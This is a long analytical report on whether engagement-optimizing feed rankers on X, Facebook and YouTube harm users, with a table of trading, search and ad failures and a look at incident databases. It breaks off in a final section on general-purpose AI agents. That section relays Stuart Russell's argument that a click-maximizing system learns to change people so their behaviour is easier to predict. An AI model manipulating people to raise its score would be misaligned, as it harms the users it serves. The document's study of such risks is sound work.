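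Even in ordinary times, operators add penalties for spam, click-bait and misinformation to a platform's ranked feed, so turning the ranking off removes those penalties along with the engagement optimizer. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts than other users. Cunningham and colleagues note that this result and the one from Facebook conflict with most other evidence on engagement and quality, and that in both cases the ranked feed included corrections for quality.

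This may explain why Facebook's ranked feed had less untrustworthy content, which Meta was trying hard to suppress, but more incivility than the unranked feed. An on-off experiment tests the optimizer and its repairs together, so a good result could mean either that the optimizer is harmless or that the repairs are working.

### Turning ranking on at X

Switching off a ranked feed may not undo its effects, because the people who leave it have already spent years with it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off in the summer of 2023. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. Without needing X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven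 weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before it began.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people who had used the chronological feed) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people who had used the ranked feed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not statistically significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | Up 0.12 standard deviations | No significant change |
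| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone with the median opinion past about 5% of other people. People who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

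To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists about 27% more likely, while posts from news organizations were 58% less likely. People who switched to the ranked feed also started following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

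Those accounts stay in the feed when a person turns the ranking off, which could explain why switching it off had no effect. This could also help explain the null results on Facebook. If so, a long-time user's chronological feed is not a clean baseline, because the ranker has already influenced whom that person follows.

Other explanations remain possible. X makes the ranked feed the default, so people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it and may react to ranking differently from other users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but couldn't adjust for personality. The group that switched the ranking on was also small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, and studies that are barely large enough to detect an effect tend to overestimate it.

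It is also debatable whether this counts as harm from a misspecified objective. Becoming more conservative is not an injury, and an equal shift to the left would raise the same issue. The public might reasonably object to a system built to hold attention changing political opinions as a side effect, but the experiment can't show whether X's tilt came from pursuing engagement or from the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found that Twitter tilted to the right well before Musk bought it, which makes a side effect more plausible.

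### Which posts the ranking promoted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) audited which tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected in February 2023. For each of 806 users, it collected the top ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

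| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

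Ranking therefore served users slightly better overall and clearly worse on politics. Because both sets of tweets came from the same moment, a change in the news can't explain the difference. But the audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. If people had learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking promoted them, those tweets would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate ranking's effect.

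Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, traced a similar mismatch to one type of engagement. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tolerance and tradition. They then compared the posts in each person's ranked and chronological feeds. The accounts people followed mostly reflected their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values.

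Replies seem to be the reason, because people usually liked posts that matched their values but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the feed resembled the posts people had replied to more than those they had liked. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply carried 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If those weights still applied and all other interactions were likes, replies would have accounted for about two-thirds of the total weight.

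The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, according to the researchers' account in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*. They think this is because Democrats objected more strongly to the posts they replied to, although Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X might simply contain more right-wing posts. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

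Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, says the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets smarter. The researchers observed only one algorithm during two months and had no weaker version to compare it with, so the study isn't direct evidence that harm grows with capability.

### Changing the weight on replies

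In July 2026, X multiplied the reply predictor's score by 15 for posts by friends. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study the next month. He said that the predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke angry responses, and that the change had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

The change alters how posts rank against each other. If the model predicts a 1% chance that someone will reply to a friend's holiday photo and a 5% chance that they will reply to a stranger's insult, then before the change the insult gets five times as many points for replies as the photo. After the change, the photo gets three times as many as the insult. The model's predictions are as accurate as before, and people who see the insult are still more likely to reply to it.

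Bier gave no figures that outsiders could check and did not say how X measured ragebait. X had probably replaced its ranker by then. *Why no one cares about your Twitter posts*, an online guide to getting noticed on X, describes the new ranker as based on Grok, a language model. The Twitter and X studies from 2023 and 2024 observed an older system. If Bier's account is right, though, one number in the formula greatly affected how much harm the same predictions did.

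### Bots on YouTube

YouTube doesn't offer a chronological version of its recommendations, so researchers need another way to estimate what people would watch without recommendations. In a study published in 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots that each began by replaying a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube would treat the bot as that person. Some bots then continued to copy what the person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first one.

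On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was largest for the people who watched the most partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, although the home page took longer to adjust. Other studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

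These results count against the popular theory that YouTube's algorithm leads ordinary viewers step by step to extremism. But the researchers ran the bots after 2019, when YouTube had already begun to demote borderline videos, so the earlier system may still have done what its critics said. Bots also can't be persuaded or upset by what they watch. A real person who found one recommended video convincing might search for more, and the researchers would have counted that search as the person's own choice.

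### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by their actions, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of how this can go wrong, even when a platform wants its users to be happy. In the model, every user has an impulsive side, which wants the next post, and a reflective side, which cares whether the visit was worth the time. The platform sees only how much the user consumes.

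This simplified version uses invented numbers. A visit starts with some worthwhile posts, each of which gives the user 3 units of value. Reading any post takes 1 unit of time. Once the worthwhile posts run out, the user's reflective side wants to leave, but after each post there is some chance that the impulsive side will scroll to another.

| Version of the feed | Worthwhile posts | Chance of scrolling on | Average posts seen per visit | Net value to the user |
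| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 | 50% | 6 | 9 |
| More worthwhile posts | 8 | 50% | 9 | 15 |
| More tempting | 5 | 80% | 9 | 6 |
| Much more tempting | 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 5 | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The feed with more worthwhile posts and the more tempting feed have the same engagement, but compared with the original feed, the first makes the user better off and the second makes the user worse off. In the last row, a visit would average 24 posts and leave the user 9 units worse off. The user's reflective side can foresee this, so the user quits. An operator that kept making the feed more tempting would see engagement rise from 6 to 14 posts and then fall to zero without warning.

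A stronger optimizer could therefore help or hurt users, depending on whether it finds better posts or more tempting ones. One possible remedy, based on the model, is to consider whether people keep coming back, not just how much they consume in a visit. But as with search engines, this works only if people can easily leave, and the model leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a user.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and software reordered the posts to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the one produced by engagement ranking, which is based on users' behaviour. Engagement ranking was therefore no guide to what people said they wanted, though this doesn't mean it gave them the opposite.

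Ranking a feed by users' stated preferences also has problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement-based feed. Such a feed might satisfy its users but do little to help them understand their political opponents, even if the public wants them to.

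A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side for people to choose. Rating posts one at a time may also miss part of what people want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about the balance and diversity of the feed as a whole, which no score for a single post can measure.

### Engagement, retention and quality

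Platforms have run much longer experiments than academics have. The economist Tom Cunningham summarizes several general conclusions from them in *Ranking by Engagement*. Feeds ranked by engagement consistently bring people back more than chronological feeds do, and companies' leaders care more about this retention than about clicks or likes. But the most engaging posts are often low-quality, such as click-bait, spam, scams and misinformation, so platforms can raise retention further by combining predictions of engagement with predictions of quality.

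The published evidence supports fairly well the claim that algorithmic ranking makes people use a feed more. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, the time they spent fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended. People in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding about quality, that half of the most popular Facebook posts about the 2016 US election were misinformation, far above the overall rate.

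The most informative experiment kept Facebook's ranking on but removed some of its penalties for low quality. The most important were those for click-bait and for websites stuffed with ads. After a month, people whose feeds lacked the penalties were slightly more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launch, so an ordinary test would have made removing the penalties look beneficial, just as short tests did for Google's extra ads and Bing's bug.

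Meta researchers reported in 2025 on a proxy meant to capture this long-run effect directly. They asked people whether they would come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and called the answer Retentive Relevance. It was a better predictor of whether people returned the next day than likes, clicks or other survey questions. Meta then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the final ranking. In large A/B tests, engagement and retention rose, and people saw less low-quality content.

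The result shows that engagement and quality can both improve when the proxy is poor enough to leave room for it. But the evidence is a company's account of its own product. Wanting to return also doesn't mean that users are better off, since someone with a gambling habit could truthfully answer yes to the survey question.

Predicting survey answers is also difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers. A signal that weak can still help when combined with others. At Facebook, adding predictions of whether people would call a political post worth their time cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. But optimizing such a weak proxy alone would mostly select for the model's mistakes.

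Ranking for retention can't remove all harmful content, because some of it keeps people coming back. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, which eventually drive users away, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks. Sensitive posts tend to raise both engagement and retention, and users often respond fairly positively when platforms ask about them. Measuring users' long-run behavior better will therefore tend to remove click-bait, but a feed that promotes hatred of a minority could still score well on every measure based on its users.

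### Reordering hostile posts

Researchers can also leave a platform's ranker in place and reorder what it selects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign with a browser extension that detected posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of them felt about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more felt colder.

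Piccardi and colleagues' result contrasts with the null results from switching the ranking off. A chronological feed changes thousands of things at once, some for the better and some for the worse, and their effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to affect how people felt about the other party.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last and appear on other platforms. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or use one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts that software rated as curious, compassionate or well reasoned, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. The other three added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts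 with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or were likely to interest both sides.

The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by an average of about 1.5 degrees across all five. The gap in the US has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so this would reverse roughly two and a half years of growth. On the researchers' broader index of affective polarization, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations.

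People shown the alternative rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so the platforms lost very little engagement. The alternatives didn't improve wellbeing or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media. When Stray and colleagues analyzed the five alternatives separately, only two reduced polarization significantly.

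The experiment may underestimate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people who wrote posts had no reason to adapt to it. That lack of adaptation may also make the alternative rankers look better than they would in wide use. If a platform used one of them for everyone, publishers and campaigns would study it and try to write posts that scored as compassionate or bridging.

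### Two points on a curve

The chronological-feed experiments all compare a full-strength optimizer with almost no optimizer. If people are worse off with the optimizer, harm might grow steadily with capability, jump near full strength, or peak early and then decline. Comparing only two levels of capability can't distinguish these patterns, so the experiments don't show how harm would change if the ranker improved again.

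None of the studies that come closest to varying the strength of ranking isolates the effect of capability. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts both up and down, which gives three levels of exposure to compare, but they changed how many such posts people saw rather than how well X predicted engagement. Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in steps, and X raised the weight of replies to friends. Removing Facebook's quality penalties made the ranking favor engagement more strongly, but the predictions behind it stayed the same. These tests show that harm is sensitive to what the proxy rewards and how strongly the operator optimizes for it.

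Intermediate strengths are hard to test. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a feed's full formula often has hundreds of terms besides its predictions of engagement. Platforms can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations of weights, because each one requires a large, long experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

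Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, by a standard calculation. If a ranker half as strong had half the effect, detecting it would take about 25,000 people in each group, which is more than five times the number who finished the entire X experiment.

A direct test would keep the ranking formula fixed and change only the quality of the predictions. For example, a platform could rank some people's feeds with its current model, others' with a model from five years ago and others' with one trained on a hundredth of the data, then compare how much hostile or false content each group saw. Exposure to such content would be much easier to measure than wellbeing, because a platform can count the posts. Companies already compare a new model with the old one before launching it, so they are well placed to run this test. Those comparisons could provide much of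 the missing evidence if companies recorded harm as carefully as engagement.

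## Taken together, did harm follow capability, or speed, reach and slow correction?

No company has published a test that changes only how well its ranker predicts, so this section compares cases to weigh capability against rival explanations. The table covers twelve failures in trading, search, advertising and feeds, and compares each system's capability with that of whatever came before it. Detection time runs from the start of the harm to the first clear sign of it, and correction time from the start of the harm to the first substantial fix.

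| Case | Proxy | Capability compared with predecessor | Reach | Severity per decision | Severity in total | Who bore the harm | Time to detection | Time to correction | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | A fund's target share of stocks | Higher, but a simple rule | About 40% of futures sales, excluding market makers | Unknown | Stocks down 20%; insurers' part disputed | All investors | Press warning a week before | About a year | Misspecification |
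| Quant funds, 2007 | Each fund's returns | Probably higher | Unknown | Unknown | Some funds lost 10–30% in a week | The funds' investors | Days | Unknown | Misspecification |
| Flash Crash sell program, 2010 | 9% of the last minute's volume | Lower | One $4.1 billion sale | Small for most trades, extreme for over 20,000 | About $1 trillion, briefly | Other investors and the seller | Minutes | Minutes for a pause, five weeks for new rules | Misspecification |
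| Knight Capital, 2012 | None involved | Not relevant | 154 stocks | About $115 per trade | Over $460 million | Mostly Knight | Warnings before trading began | 45 minutes | Fault |
| Content farms on Google, to 2011 | Relevance score | Higher | 11.8% of US queries noticeably changed by the fix | Unknown | Unknown | Searchers and better publishers | Unknown | Unknown; partial fix in 2011 | Misspecification |
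| Bug in a Bing test, by 2012 | Queries and revenue per user | Lower | Users in one test | Unknown | Unknown | Searchers | Unknown | Unknown | Fault that exposed misspecification |
| Extra ads on Google, to 2015 | Short-run revenue | Unknown | Google's search users | Probably small | Unknown | Users and Google | Unknown | Unknown | Misspecification |
| Skewed job and housing ads on Facebook | Predicted response | Higher | Unknown | One missed opportunity | Unknown | People who never saw the ads | Unknown; outside tests by 2019 | At least three years; partial | Misspecification |
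| Scam ads at Meta | Bid × predicted response | Higher | 15 billion high-risk ads a day | Tiny on average, large for victims | Unknown | Defrauded users | Unknown | Incomplete in late 2026 | Misuse and accepted trade-off |
| Borderline videos on YouTube, to 2019 | Watch time | Much higher | Part of a billion hours of viewing a day | Unknown | Unknown | Viewers and the public | Unknown, but years before the fix | Years | Misspecification, then trade-off |
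| Facebook in Myanmar, 2017 | Engagement | Unknown; similar to other countries | Up to 20 million users | Unknown | 10,000 deaths or more; Facebook's part unknown | The Rohingya | Unknown | At least a year; partial | Misuse; ranking's role uncertain |
| Facebook's MSI formula, 2018 | Points for comments, reactions and reshares | About the same | Nearly 3 billion users | Unknown | Unknown | Users, publishers and the public | Months | Over two years; partial | Misspecification, then trade-off |

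The trading rows have the most complete figures because trading losses are measured in money. CNNMoney (2010) put the market value briefly lost in the Flash Crash at $1 trillion, and Lo cites press reports for the funds' losses in August 2007. Even the best-documented feed case has no usable figure. Hagey and Horwitz report that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, before Facebook changed its formula, so the figure doesn't measure how much the ranking contributed.

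### Capability

Six of the twelve systems were more capable than their predecessors, or probably were. This is weaker evidence that harm grew with capability than it seems, because these systems improved almost every year, so most failures would follow an improvement even if capability did no harm. The table also contains only failures, so finding out whether more capable systems fail more often would require knowing how many of them ran for years without trouble.

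The best argument that harm followed capability is that a cruder system could hardly have produced some of the harms. A platform has to predict well to pick out the people most likely to believe a scam, or to gather families' home videos for viewers who had been watching sexual content.

However, some of the largest losses came from the very simple rules behind portfolio insurance and the Flash Crash. These rules did damage because people used them to trade enormous amounts. On October 19, 1987, ten sellers accounted for half of the futures volume not traded by market makers, and many of the ten were portfolio insurers, according to Carlson. The sale that preceded the 2010 Flash Crash was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position that year (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). Instead of using an algorithm, the trader could have sold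 the contracts as a block, handed them to a broker or managed the sale personally, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out.

Facebook's 2018 formula also counts against capability, because the complaints followed a change in the proxy rather than in the quality of the predictions.

### Speed and coupling

To separate speed from the rest of capability, we can ask whether fast systems did great damage even when they chose badly. Knight's router and the 2010 sell program both chose badly and did great damage. Coupling is how easily trouble in one system spreads to another. Lo argues that in financial failures, many firms respond to an unexpected loss in the same way at the same time, and that technology has added links through which such losses can spread.

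The day after the 1987 crash was close to an experiment on how links between markets affect prices. Index arbitrageurs traded on gaps between the prices of stock index futures and the stocks themselves, which carried selling from one market into the other. On Tuesday morning, the New York Stock Exchange stopped them from using its automatic order system. Around midday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many index options and futures. Stocks began to rise, then fell again when futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., as Carlson recounts.

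The timing suggests that the link between the markets was making the fall worse, although the Federal Reserve had also promised support that morning. But cutting the link also removed arbitrageurs, who would normally have bought some of the futures that portfolio insurers were selling. Without them, the insurers' selling pushed futures prices down. A link between markets can spread a shock or help absorb it, depending on whether the other market still has willing buyers.

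Speed and coupling account for the sudden failures but leave much of the table unexplained. Skewed job ads and scam ads caused harm over years without any chain reaction. The fastest market shocks also reversed soonest, so speed alone is a poor guide to total harm.

Feeds do have a slower kind of coupling, because people who post adapt to the ranking and to each other. Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better under the new formula. If so, the ranking affected the policies voters could choose from, including those voters who never used Facebook.

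### Reach

Reach multiplies whatever harm a system does, and it can also make each decision more harmful. A large audience makes a ranking worth gaming. It also makes other businesses dependent on the platform, so a change to its formula can harm them in a way that a small platform's could not. Topix, a news and community forum site, had 53% less traffic in the first half of 2018, after Facebook changed its formula, than in the previous six months. Topix's former chief executive told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had been the site's major source of traffic.

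But the largest systems were not always the worst. Myanmar had only around 1% of Facebook's users, and Google had less spam in its product searches than Bing did, though far more people used it. Operators of large systems have more to lose and more money to spend on repairs. Reach therefore explains much of why a large failure does more total harm than a small one, but not why one system fails and another of the same size doesn't.

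### Weak correction

The time a harm lasts matters as much as its reach:

total harm = decisions per day × average harm per decision × days until correction

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and each costs somebody a tenth of a cent on average, or $1,000 a day in all. The harm comes to $7,000 if the operator fixes the problem in a week and about $1.1 million if the fix takes three years. A better optimizer fixed within a week would have to do more than 150 times as much harm per decision to reach the three-year total.

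This arithmetic exaggerates the importance of correction, because people also respond faster to larger losses. Knight lost about $10 million a minute and could not have sustained that for three years. Better evidence comes from operators that changed how they dealt with a harm while the optimizer stayed the same or improved. The share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned content halved while a special team worked on it, then rose again after Meta disbanded the team. YouTube reported a 70% fall in American viewing of recommended borderline videos while its ranker was getting better.

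The evidence from Meta and YouTube makes weak correction the best explanation for the harms that lasted. Weak correction can't explain how a harm starts, though, and the worst minutes of the Flash Crash were over before regulators could act. Speed and coupling better explain sudden harms like that one. Hasty corrections can also do damage, as the trading halts of August 2015 did.

### Do operators fix what costs them money first?

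If companies respond mainly to their own losses, we would expect them to fix a proxy sooner when it loses them money than when it harms other people. Several cases fit this prediction. Google halved its mobile search ads after experiments showed that fewer ads would earn it more in the long run. Knight stopped its router within 45 minutes, although according to the SEC, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened and nobody acted on them that day.

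Harms to outsiders lasted longer. Facebook did not limit downstream points for political and health posts until more than two years after it introduced the new formula. Meta agreed to correct the delivery of housing ads only in a legal settlement, three years after researchers showed that delivery was skewed.

Easier measurement could explain part of this difference. Companies check revenue every day, whereas few routinely count the people who never saw a job ad. But Facebook's data scientists noticed problems with the 2018 formula within months, so slow detection can't explain most of the delay in correcting it.

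Not every case fits the pattern:

- **The Flash Crash** mostly harmed investors other than the seller, yet the SEC (2010) approved pauses for individual stocks just five weeks later. Regulators made this repair, so an outside authority can act quickly even when the firm responsible has little reason to.
- **YouTube** gave up a fifth of its views in 2012 to stop rewarding misleading videos. It may have expected the change to pay off eventually, but the immediate cost was large.
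- **Facebook** kept counting angry reactions until September 2020, although dropping them caused no measurable fall in activity. Money can't fully explain a delay in making a repair that turned out to be free, though Facebook may not have known that beforehand.
- **The quant funds** stood to lose heavily from holding the same stocks as their rivals, but they had not protected themselves when the losses began.

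Companies' reports to investors show a similar difference in attention. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings to US regulators before and after. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the omission doesn't prove that the companies were unaware of these harms. But it left investors with little information they could use to press for a repair.

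The response to harm may also depend on who the victim is. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found only 48 with a tagged public response. It reports tentative evidence that organizations received more substantial responses than individual users did, for example a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

Disclosure could speed up repairs. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. Mine injuries are much easier to count than a feed's effects on politics, so a similar rule might achieve less for platforms.

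### Dropping and reclassifying cases

Four of the twelve cases in the table are doubtful examples of misspecification. Knight's loss and Bing's poor results came from faults, and outsiders started the harm in the scam-ad and Myanmar cases. Across all twelve cases, six systems were more capable than their predecessors, or probably so. Excluding the four doubtful cases makes it five of eight. Also excluding portfolio insurance, because regulators disagreed about its role, makes it four of seven. With so few cases, these differences are too small to support the claim that harm grew with capability.

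Removing Myanmar matters more for severity, because it has by far the highest death toll in the table. Facebook's moderation there was very weak, so this also removes the most serious example of weak correction, but scam ads, skewed ads, YouTube and the 2018 formula remain as examples.

Scam ads could also count as misspecification, because the auction favors an ad that fools more people. They would then support both the capability and slow-correction explanations, since Meta's delivery system was highly capable and its enforcement was weak. The case can't show which caused more of the harm, although the quick fall and rise in China suggest that enforcement had a large effect.

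Treating YouTube's borderline videos and Facebook's formula purely as accepted trade-offs would change the answer most. Three of the six remaining misspecification cases would be from trading, so speed and coupling would look like the main explanation. But much of this result would come from the definitions. A harm that an operator knowingly leaves in place counts as a trade-off, so excluding trade-offs removes many of the slowest corrections.

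### Counting harm per decision

The ranking of cases also changes if severity means harm per decision. The Flash Crash briefly erased about $1 trillion, but more than 98% of shares traded within 10% of their earlier prices, according to the two US regulators' joint report. In its order against Knight, the SEC counted more than 4 million trades, which works out at about $115 lost on each. Knight's broken system therefore did the most harm per decision of the systems with a reliable figure.

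Scam ads show the opposite problem. Meta's estimate of 15 billion high-risk ads a day comes to about 5.5 trillion a year. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on any social platform. Even if worldwide losses were ten times as high and all came from Meta's ads, the average would be less than half a cent per ad, though some victims lose their savings.

What counts as one decision is also debatable. The mutual fund's choice to sell $4.1 billion of contracts may be the most harmful decision in the table if it counts as one, but the harm per decision is far smaller if each of the program's orders counts separately.

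Whether harm is measured per decision or in total also affects which explanation looks stronger. An average per decision leaves out the number of decisions and the time until correction, so reach and weak correction can affect it only indirectly. Capability then looks more important, and that explanation has some experimental support, since Facebook's job ads were more skewed when the system optimized for responses. Counting total harm gives more weight to reach and correction.

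### How incident databases collect cases

Twelve cases are too few for statistics, but public databases now list thousands of AI incidents. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Both rely mostly on news reports.

People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them. The database had 1,460 incidents in 2026, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors sent in stories they happened to come across. The count therefore depends partly on what a small group of people reads.

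The OECD's automated monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as involving actual harm, potential harm or neither, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to count later coverage as a separate event. The OECD switched to this method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older cases, so differences between counts from before and after that date could reflect the change in method.

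Both databases can miss the kinds of failure in the table. The OECD's monitor considers only events that the news service has tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, and an article about a simple trading rule or a search update might not get such a tag. The AI Incident Database includes Facebook's 2018 formula, but only as one incident with a single report. A simple count therefore gives it the same weight as one chatbot's offensive reply, even though the feed had nearly 3 billion users.

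### Press attention and missing denominators

Recorded incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to counts from Stanford's AI Index cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Greater capability could explain the increase, but so could wider use or more reporting.

Press attention can raise or lower the count of reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting has the larger effect. Sudden, alarming events are also more newsworthy than gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that harms such as growing dependency rarely produce an event to report. A database built from news will therefore tend to contain more flash crashes than slow changes in politics,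 which makes speed look more important than it is.

Some researchers try to correct for these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to allow for changes in public attention, and estimates how long reports usually take to arrive. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares each theme's share of coverage instead of raw counts. But one theme's share can fall just because reporters are writing more about another.

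The most serious gap is the missing denominator, the number of times people used a system and could have been harmed. To show how much this matters, Mengesha and colleagues considered American chatbot users who sought support over thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and estimated in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
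| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Six times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The incident count rose sixfold while the estimated rate of harm fell. The estimates are rough because they rely on OpenAI's figures for other companies' chatbots, but they show how a count can rise steeply while a system becomes safer per use. Trading firms, search engines and ad platforms seldom publish the figures needed for the same calculation.

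### Failures that nobody reports

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident must pass before it enters a database. Somebody must notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, the database will contain about 1.6% of all incidents. If 60% pass, it will contain about 4.7%, so modest improvements in reporting could triple the count without any change in harm.

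Companies seldom disclose their own failures. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Outsiders know about Bing's bug because Microsoft's researchers chose to publish it, and about much of Meta's scam problem because Reuters obtained internal documents. Similar failures at more secretive companies may never be counted.

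Operators also choose which systems to release. Suppose a company launches a ranker only if it promotes a harmful post no more than once in 1,000 rankings in tests. If stronger rankers tend to be more harmful, the company will patch or shelve the worst ones, and those it launches will look about equally safe. The number of recorded incidents could then stay flat even if rankers became more dangerous before launch and took more work to make safe.

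This kind of selection protects the public only from harms that the company tests for and will accept losses to prevent. Facebook was not willing to accept the full loss when it chose the weaker version of its "bad for the world" model.

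## What can this record tell us about general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose AI agent carries out many kinds of tasks by writing code, browsing the web or using other software. Developers usually build agents on large language models and train them, like feed rankers, to raise a score. Some researchers see feeds as a small, early version of what could go wrong with such agents. Others see the history of automation as one of people noticing harm and correcting it.

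### Feeds as a warning

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has argued most directly from feeds to general-purpose agents. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that a feed can win more clicks by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict than by just sending them what they like. The last step below comes from *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), which makes the general argument.

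1. A feed's algorithm learns to maximize clicks over the long run, beyond the next click.
2. Predictable people click more in the long run, so changing people can raise the score.
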